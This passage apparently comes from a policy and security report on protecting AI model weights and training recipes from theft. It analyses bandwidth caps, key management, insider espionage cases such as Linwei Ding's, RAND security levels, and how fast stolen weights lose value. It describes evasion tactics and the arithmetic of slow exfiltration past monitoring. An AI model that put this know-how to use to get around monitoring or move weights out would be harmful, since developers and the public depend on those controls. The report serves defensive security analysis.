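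The steps can happen years apart and in either order. The thief could take a backup in January and obtain the key from a careless administrator in June. An alarm about the stolen backup might seem unimportant at first, because the file is unreadable.

None of the cases above involved both steps, but some resemble one of them. Schulte took the CIA's files from backups rather than the working system. Google and other companies have linked Storm-0558 to the 2011 theft from the security company RSA of secret keys that generated login codes for tens of millions of users, so this state group's record of stealing keys appears to go back to at least 2011.

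This kind of theft is also harder to respond to. When Microsoft invalidated its signing key, its servers could reject every pass signed with it. A developer cannot invalidate a stolen decryption key this way, because the thief unlocks the weights on their own computer. Re-encrypting the backups with a new key protects only against future thefts. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

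A developer can limit the damage from a stolen key by encrypting each backup and drive with its own key, so that each key unlocks only one copy. The developer can also divide a key into parts held by different people or sites. If a thief has an independent 10 percent chance of getting each of three parts, the chance of getting all three is 0.1 percent. The chances are not independent if the same administrator manages all three systems, and dividing the key does not help if someone copied it when it was created.

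Special hardware can also store a key and use it without revealing it. This helps most if the hardware decrypts the weights itself. In a common arrangement, the hardware only unlocks a second key, which an ordinary server then uses to decrypt the weights. A thief who controls that server can take the second key instead. The simplest precaution is to keep fewer encrypted copies outside the cap and delete old ones, although deleting a copy doesn't help if a thief already has it.

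### Does a cap force thieves to take greater risks?

Supporters of caps can reply that caps were not designed to stop these thefts. Greenblatt's 2024 proposal, for example, was meant to prevent only theft by people who do not breach the data centre's physical security. On this view, a cap is useful because it pushes thieves towards methods that cost more, expose them to arrest and require more people.

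The CIA case offers some evidence that size may protect data even against an insider with administrator rights. The task force concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold folder", which contained the final versions of the CIA's tools. One of its reasons was that the folder held several terabytes, which made it harder to export. But the investigators also noted that the folder was better protected, and they lacked good logs, so size was only one possible reason. A 1.05 TB model is also smaller than the folder.

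Insiders risk arrest. Schulte received 40 years in prison for espionage and other crimes, Martin received nine, and Snowden has remained in Russia since 2013. Members of Storm-0558, who worked remotely, faced much less danger. An intelligence service that has to recruit an employee also risks approaching someone who reports it. However, the punishments came after the data had left, and the risk of punishment did not deter these three men. Nor did it deter Nghia Pho, an NSA employee who removed "massive troves" of secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison*.

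The claim about the number of people is weaker. Schulte and Martin apparently needed no accomplices, and Snowden's colleagues helped him without knowing what he was doing. All three men also used cheap methods. A cap makes a remote attacker find at least one insider, but it changes nothing for an insider who already has access and wants to steal. Insiders who take documents about training methods need even less storage space.

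Storm-0558 is a different kind of counterexample, because the group used a stolen key without any known insider. It still needed great skill. Security researchers have tracked the group for more than 20 years, and investigators describe the group behind the earlier attacks as well resourced and deeply knowledgeable about login systems. A cap may therefore push a criminal gang towards a method it lacks the skill to use, but a capable state can switch to one it already knows.

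The other defences were weak in these cases. The CIA's network had almost none of the controls described above, and Microsoft had stopped replacing the key. A developer with strict searches, separate keys and two-person access might do much better, but none of these cases involved that combination.

The attacker's option to use an insider instead of the network also limits how tight a cap is worth setting. If detection takes 10 days on average and response takes one day, a thief has a 7 percent chance of completing a 28-day transfer. Suppose the same attacker has a 30 percent chance of succeeding through an insider. The chance of completing a network transfer already falls to 30 percent when the transfer takes 13 days, so lowering the cap below about 80 GB a day provides no further protection against this attacker. If searches and two-person access cut the insider's chance to 10 percent,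 tightening the cap is useful until the transfer takes 24 days.

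## Case reports and studies: theft of training recipes

An insider may not need a storage device to steal the training recipe, because some of its most valuable parts fit on a sheet of paper or in a person's memory. A common objection to bandwidth caps is therefore that a thief who cannot get the weights will take the recipe instead.

### What a recipe contains

The RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues covers what it calls algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. They fall into three groups:

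- **Training:** the design of the model, the methods for selecting and cleaning its data, and the rules that predict how performance improves with size.
- **Post-training:** cheaper methods that improve a model after its main training, such as adjusting it according to people's ratings of its answers.
- **Operation:** ways to make a finished model faster, cheaper or better at difficult questions.

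The first two groups make up most of a training recipe. Knowing which experiments failed is also valuable because it saves a rival from repeating them.

The code for a complete training system can run to tens of thousands of lines. At 40 bytes a line, 50,000 lines come to 2 MB, which would take about five seconds to send under the four-week cap. Other parts of a recipe are only a few sentences long. Participants in RAND's research said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which modern language models are based, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect, so developers cannot count on size to protect the valuable ones.

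Dean's security forecast for AI 2027 counts a theft of secrets as successful if the attacker gets 1 KB of the most important 10 KB of information from the past month. For weights, Dean's figure is 2 TB a month, two billion times as much. The four-week cap would let 1 KB through in about two thousandths of a second. To make 1 KB take four weeks, a developer would have to limit all outgoing data to 36 bytes a day, or about six words.

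### How RAND gathered its evidence

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined a review of published work with the judgement of 20 specialists, most of them in security. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten contributed in writing. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. Participants rated how feasible each kind of attack was for attacker classes OC1 to OC5 and how well defences would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find where a proposed security level was too weak or unnecessarily strong.

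They list 44 ways to steal insights, 38 of them from RAND's earlier report on weights. The six new ones include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of staff in conversation and learning it from former employees. The participants considered human intelligence, such as recruiting or deceiving staff, the most serious threat. They also thought that even amateurs could use some methods, such as finding exposed passwords or tricking an employee.

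These ratings are informed opinions, not counts of real thefts. Only one participant was listed as a specialist in AI research, and the researchers did not try to estimate how much damage stealing a particular insight would do.

The report cites an estimate that, for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better methods together halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, a roughly threefold gain each year. If the trend still holds, a developer whose methods are a year behind needs about three times as much computing power to train an equally good model. Stealing one technique would close only part of that gap, and published research will close some of it anyway.

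### How many people know the recipe

Weights can stay on a few servers, but researchers need the training recipe to do their jobs. It exists in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and an employee can take it home without sending any data. AI tools can spread it further within a company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to all of a developer's code might reveal methods to staff who should not see them.

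In 2025 Dean estimated that about 1,000 employees at the leading American company had broad access to such secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. He thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to steal important insights. For the scenario, he assumes that 0.5 percent of staff with access are working for the other side, rising to 1 percent in 2026. He bases the lower figure loosely on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project.

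The table shows the chance that at least one person with access is passing on secrets, if each person's risk is independent.

| People with access | Chance of at least one spy at 0.5% | Chance at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 200 | 63% | 87% |
| 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 20 | 10% | 18% |

Dean expects the leading company to cut access to about 200 people in 2027 and then to about 100. Under these assumptions, the company would still have a substantial chance of employing a spy even with 100 people.

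### How to protect a recipe

RAND mainly recommends compartmentalisation, which means dividing the recipe so that few people know all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), each meant to stop the attacker class with the same number. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and adds to the protection of the weights, which can reveal some of the methods used to create them.

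| Level | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Intrusion detection and monitoring software on important computers |
| ISL2 | Encrypted disks, sharing of sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments, no personal devices or removable drives, limits on copying text and screenshots, monitoring for unusual behaviour by staff |
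| ISL4 | Isolated networks, two-person access, soundproof rooms, restrictions on travel and remote work |
| ISL5 | Work only at approved sites, no staff shared between the most secret compartments, living quarters on site |

The first two levels cost little, and many developers may already have reached them. ISL4 and ISL5 would change how a company works and could require government help and years of preparation. They would also slow research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The participants largely agreed that defending against states would require strong, expensive protection, but disagreed about whether it was worth it.

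A bandwidth cap is much less disruptive for researchers. A developer could therefore make its weights hard to steal while its recipe remains easy to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably choose WSL4, the fourth level of security for weights, and only ISL2 for its insights if it considers the weights the more likely target.

### Linwei Ding and Google's AI infrastructure

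Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, committed the best-documented theft of AI know-how. He worked on software for the company's AI data centres, so he was allowed to see many of the files he took. The dates below come from the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which gives the prosecution's account.

| Date | Event | Days since first upload |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding begins uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account | 0 |
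| 2 May 2023 | He makes the last of these uploads | 346 |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files to a second personal account while in China | 560 |
| 8 December 2023 | After Google notices, he tells an investigator he wanted a record of his work and signs a statement that he has deleted everything | 566 |
| 26 December 2023 | He resigns | 584 |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns that he presented his own company to investors in Beijing, suspends his access and finds the earlier uploads | 587 |
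| 6 January 2024 | The FBI searches his home, the day before his booked flight to Beijing | 595 |

Google monitored and logged certain data transfers, and software and analysts looked for suspicious activity. Ding copied the contents of files into new documents before uploading them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. He also had a colleague scan his access badge so he appeared to be in the office while he was in China.

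Google noticed the December upload within six days but accepted Ding's explanation. Three weeks later, after learning about his company, it found the earlier uploads, the last of which was by then 241 days old. The evidence was in Google's logs, so a full search on 8 December could have revealed them. The delay may have mattered because, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which was after he signed the statement.

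Accounts of how much he took differ because they count different things. The Department of Justice based its first indictment, in March 2024, on more than 500 files, and its second on more than 1,000. At the trial, prosecutors presented evidence of more than 2,000 pages. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) gives a total of about 14,000 pages, of which 105 contained trade secrets. At 10,000 pages per gigabyte, the rate the government used in Harold Martin's case, 14,000 pages would take up 1.4 GB. That much data could leave in 54 minutes under the four-week cap. Spread over 346 days, it is about 4 MB a day, or one ten-thousandth of what the cap allows.

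The files described Google's AI processors, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of processors work together, but they were not a complete recipe for a particular model. A rival would still have needed to build the processors or buy others, and then develop a model to train on them. In November 2023 Ding sent members of his company's chat group a document stating that they had experience with Google's platform and "just need to replicate and upgrade it". But the company was still raising money then, 18 months after his first upload.

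In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that he knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

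The sentence is far shorter than the 40 years Joshua Schulte received for espionage and other crimes, so a thief who takes company secrets may face a lighter punishment than one who takes state secrets. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but Google took 19 months to discover it. An intelligence service that trained and directed an employee could expect to do better.

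### xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI

Know-how can also leave when employees change jobs. In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that former xAI employees had taken confidential information to their new jobs there. xAI alleged that two of them stole source code while in contact with an OpenAI recruiter, according to Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*.

A federal judge dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had not described any misconduct by OpenAI itself, but she let xAI file a new version (Reuters, *US judge dismisses xAI trade-secrets lawsuit against rival OpenAI for now*, 2026). In June she dismissed the new version without allowing another. She reasoned that asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026).

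The rulings concerned xAI's allegations about OpenAI and did not decide whether the former employees had taken anything. The case shows how hard it can be for a developer trying to protect its recipe to hold a competitor responsible when staff move. According to lawyers interviewed for *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* (Schliep, 2026), AI companies increasingly use such lawsuits against competitors and former employees. A lawsuit may discourage future theft, but people will still know the methods they have already learned.

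### What a thief still needs after stealing a recipe

Someone with the weights can run the model at once and adapt it without new research, while someone with only the recipe needs processors, training data, skilled staff and time. But the recipe can improve every model its new owner trains, whereas the weights provide only one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider some insights more strategically valuable than any single set of weights.

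The Chinese company DeepSeek has been cited as an example of what good methods can achieve. Its models competed with leading American ones on several tests, reportedly after training with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of one model, but this excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts estimate that the company has spent well over $500 million on hardware. Better methods reduced the number of processors DeepSeek needed, but it still needed many.

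The table compares the two kinds of theft for attackers of different sizes. It assumes that the original developer trained the 1.05 TB example model on 100,000 processors for three months, and that the attacker's own methods are a year behind, so the attacker needs three times as much computing power.

| Attacker's processors | Training with its own methods | Training with the stolen recipe | Stealing the weights under the four-week cap |
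|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9 months | 3 months | 28 days |
| 10,000 | 7.5 years | 2.5 years | 28 days |
| 1,000 | 75 years | 25 years | 28 days |

These times are a best case for stealing the recipe, because they hold only if the attacker already has the data, gets the whole recipe at once and makes it work on the first attempt. A method designed for Google's processors, for example, may need a lot of work before it runs well on another company's.

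For the largest attacker, stealing the recipe and training a model can still be faster than stealing the weights. A cautious thief who uses only a tenth of the four-week cap needs 280 days to take the weights, about six months longer than training with the recipe. If the cap were below about 11.5 GB a day, training with the recipe would be faster even for a thief who uses the full allowance. Tightening the cap further doesn't delay this attacker's access to a comparable model, but it gives the defender more time to catch anyone who tries to take the weights. For the two smaller attackers, training takes too long for the recipe to substitute for the weights.

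### The better prize for each attacker

**A criminal group** would usually want the weights, which it could run on a few rented servers. It could try to sell a stolen recipe to a company or a state, but it could not use most of the recipe itself. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and RAND's OC3 attackers have at most $1 million for an operation. If a cap keeps the group from getting the weights, the recipe is not an equally useful alternative.

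A rival firm would usually rather steal a training recipe than model weights. It already has processors, data and staff, and can mix stolen methods with its own work, where outsiders would struggle to spot them. Selling access to a stolen model would be riskier, because the owner might identify it from a watermark or its answers. The firm can also learn a lot legally by hiring people. A bandwidth cap does little to change any of this.

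A state with large computing resources can use both stolen weights and a stolen recipe. The weights give it a working model immediately, which it could use for intelligence work or to speed up its own AI research, as China does in the scenario AI 2027. The recipe helps it build later models. A state with few processors would benefit much more from the weights than from the recipe, though it would still need enough hardware to run the model for many users.

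All three could also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on answers from the original's public interface. A bandwidth cap cannot prevent this without blocking the answers customers pay for.

The objection that thieves will switch to the recipe is therefore strongest for rival firms and well-equipped states, and weak for criminal groups. But it depends on the attacker having to choose between the recipe and the weights. An OC4 operation has 100 people, including specialists in recruiting insiders, and the recipe is worth stealing whether or not a cap protects the weights. If a state running such an operation would have stolen both, a cap that stops the transfer of the weights reduces the harm, because the state then needs months and a lot of computing power for training. If the operation can pursue only one, the cap mainly redirects its effort towards the developer's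 staff. A developer that tightens its cap against states should therefore also reduce the number of people who know the whole recipe.

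## Trend data: how long stolen weights keep their value

A bandwidth cap works against an unnoticed theft only if the transfer takes longer than the weights stay valuable to the thief. How long that is depends on what the thief wants them for. A company that steals a leading model to compete with its owner loses its advantage once everyone else has an equally good model, but a criminal who wants help breaking into computers can still use the stolen model after better ones appear.

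### How fast an advantage over rivals fades

One way to measure the first kind of value is by how long an open-weight model, which anyone can download, takes to match the stolen one. After that, the thief could get the same abilities for free. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed one.

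Epoch AI compares models using its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results. An open-weight model counted as caught up if it outscored the leading model in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. This rule favors open-weight models, and the average lag is six months if they must have the higher score outright.

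For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher when it came out five months earlier. GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 159.4.

The gap averaged 8 points. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point rise takes almost seven months, which is closer to the stricter estimate than to four months.

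Even these figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and developers do not always release their best models. A thief inside a developer's network might take a model before its release and so have more time to use it.

Epoch AI also measured how many days each model led the index before a higher-scoring model came out. GPT-4 led for 352 days. The 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Any higher score counts as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error, so a stricter rule would make some of these leads longer.

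The seven-week figure matters only for a thief who needs the very best model. If the transfer started on release day and took four weeks, that thief would typically have three weeks left before another model took the lead. Most thieves would still gain from a model that had fallen to second or third place, so the time open-weight models take to catch up is usually a better guide to how long stolen weights keep their value.

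Newer figures for general ability are less complete. Using a different index, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Globaia, a website that republishes Epoch AI's scores, lists a new top score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That is about 15 points above GPT-5.5 Pro after roughly seven months, a much faster rise than 14 points a year. The comparison is loose because Epoch AI revises old scores when it adds new tests.

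### What cap would outlast the advantage

Rinberg's example of a theft too slow to matter takes two years, six times the four-month lag. At 14 points a year, the top score would rise by 28 points in two years, more than the 24-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A developer worried only about competitors could therefore settle for a much shorter delay.

For each shelf life, the table shows the most data a thief could steal per day if transferring the 1.05 TB example model has to take that long. The last column assumes compression to 1.15 bits per parameter.

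| Shelf life | Basis | Limit for the full weights | Limit for compressed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | Median time at the top | 21 GB a day | 3.1 GB a day |
| 4 months | Average lag of open-weight models | 8.6 GB a day | 1.2 GB a day |
| 6 months | The same lag under the stricter rule | 5.8 GB a day | 0.8 GB a day |
| 2 years | Rinberg's illustration | 1.4 GB a day | 0.2 GB a day |

A service that sends out 1 TB of text a day could not operate under any of these limits, even if it compressed its answers to a tenth of their size. The output check would work better for such a service because it adds seven months to a theft of the full weights, which is longer than either estimate of the lag. But a thief who compresses the weights needs only a month and is then still about three months ahead of the free models.

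How long stolen weights keep their value also depends on how good the thief's own models are. A rival that is normally two months behind the leader gains at most two months from the theft, so a two-month delay would eliminate the gain.

### Capabilities that stay useful

A model that can help someone attack a power company keeps that ability when a better model appears. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) presents a RAND model of how dangerous capabilities spread, in which each potential user compares the value of a capability with the cost of getting it. After a leading developer demonstrates a capability, reproducing it tends to get cheaper as hardware and methods improve and knowledge spreads. More people and groups then find it worth having, so the authorities have more of them to watch. Eventually enforcement may take more work than the authorities can sustain,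 even if their policy never changes.

Suppose a capability costs $100 million to reproduce at first and the cost falls by two-thirds each year. A group that values the capability at $10 million would have to wait about 2.1 years before reproducing it was worth the cost, and a group that values it at $1 million would have to wait about 4.2 years. Stealing the model's weights would let either group skip the rest of that wait as soon as the transfer ends.

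| Transfer time | Time gained by the $10 million group | Time gained by the $1 million group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 2 years | 4.1 years |
| 4 months | 1.8 years | 3.9 years |
| 2 years | 5 weeks | 2.2 years |

With these invented figures, a four-week delay reduces the thief's gain by only 2 to 4 percent. Even with a two-year delay, the smaller group would have the capability long before it could have afforded it.

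Sytsma concludes that controls which raise the cost of a capability, such as export controls, can delay its spread for a limited period but may not contain it permanently. Governments and companies should use that period to secure whatever else is needed to turn the capability into harm. For a weapon, that might mean controlling materials and equipment that remain scarce after the model is easy to get. The framework, which RAND calls stylised, explains how costs, demand and enforcement affect one another but does not measure how fast the cost of any real capability falls. A bandwidth cap also differs from an export control because it slows one way of getting a finished model without changing the cost of building one.

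### Are public models further behind in dangerous skills?

A thief could get the same capability much sooner than by waiting for the stolen weights to transfer if a company releases an open-weight model that has it. General benchmark scores may not predict well when that will happen, because open-weight models may be further behind in the skills that make theft dangerous than those scores suggest.

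For cyberattacks, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. That is longer than the four-month general lag Epoch AI found, but about the same as the six months under its stricter rule. The two studies also cover different periods, so they do not establish that open-weight models lag more in cyber skills.

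The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran separate tests, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap appears to have narrowed.

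Other test results differ on how much the remaining gap matters. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. But in tests by the company Vals, an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73 percent of tasks on simulated company networks, compared with 81 percent for OpenAI's restricted cyber model, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*.

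Models released a few months apart can differ greatly in what they let an attacker do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models took control of it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429. The network had no human defenders, which made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, but a thief with the weights could try to remove those too.

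AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other skills, so the results don't provide an estimate of how long a stolen model would stay ahead of public ones in, for example, helping someone make a biological weapon. The lag also depends on companies continuing to publish weights. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. If developers never released the weights of such models, stolen weights would keep their advantage for longer.

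The table compares three undetected transfers that start on the day of release. It uses a lag of four to six months for general ability and six to seven months for cyber skills.

| Transfer time | Lead over open-weight models in general ability | Lead in cyber skills | Can the thief still use the dangerous skills? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 3 to 5 months | 5 to 6 months | Yes |
| 4 months | Up to 2 months | 2 to 3 months | Yes |
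| 2 years | None | None | Yes, but so can anyone who downloads a public model |

### A thief who uses the model for research

A rival can use a stolen model for its own research immediately and keep the results after the model is out of date. Suppose the model makes the rival's research 50 percent faster until an equally good free model appears. If that takes four months and there is no bandwidth cap, the rival gains two months of extra progress. A four-week transfer reduces this gain to about six and a half weeks, and a four-month transfer eliminates it. Each week of delay therefore reduces the rival's gain by half a week, even if nobody discovers the theft.

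The extra progress could also grow. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) examines when an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level ability) becomes permanent. Although rivals can usually imitate and invest until the lead disappears, RAND describes a case in which the leader reinvests its gains and pulls further ahead. The report is not about theft, but if a stolen model started such a cycle, a four-month delay would be much more valuable than the table suggests. A four-week delay would still leave the thief most of the lag to start the cycle.

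### What a few weeks can still buy

A four-week delay is worth very little against a thief who wants dangerous skills if nobody notices the theft or uses the time to prepare. The delay is worth more if software companies can use the same model to find and fix flaws before the thief has all of the weights, which they can do without knowing that a theft is under way.

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, when it had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find software flaws on its own. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview's release. If a thief stole a model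 to find such flaws, the weights lose value each time a company fixes one first.

However, a fix protects people only once they install it, and attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Anthropic had Mythos Preview examine 18 Firefox fixes, and it built working attacks from eight of them. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. They obtained working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months because some users update slowly (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026).

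Suppose a company takes two weeks to write a fix, and every two weeks after that, half of the users who still lack it install it. Half of the computers are then still vulnerable when a four-week transfer ends, compared with about one in 200 after a four-month transfer. Four weeks may therefore be enough time to write many fixes but not to install them on most computers.

A developer can lengthen this period by giving software companies access to the model before deploying it more widely. If the companies start four weeks before a thief begins a four-week transfer, they have eight weeks in total, and only one computer in eight is still vulnerable when the transfer ends. But the weights can already be stolen during those first four weeks, so the developer has to cap outgoing data from the day it finishes training the model.

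Some organisations cannot update on that schedule. One critic of open-weight releases points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a hospital cannot adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. No software update can protect against a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and four weeks is very little time to tighten controls on laboratory materials.
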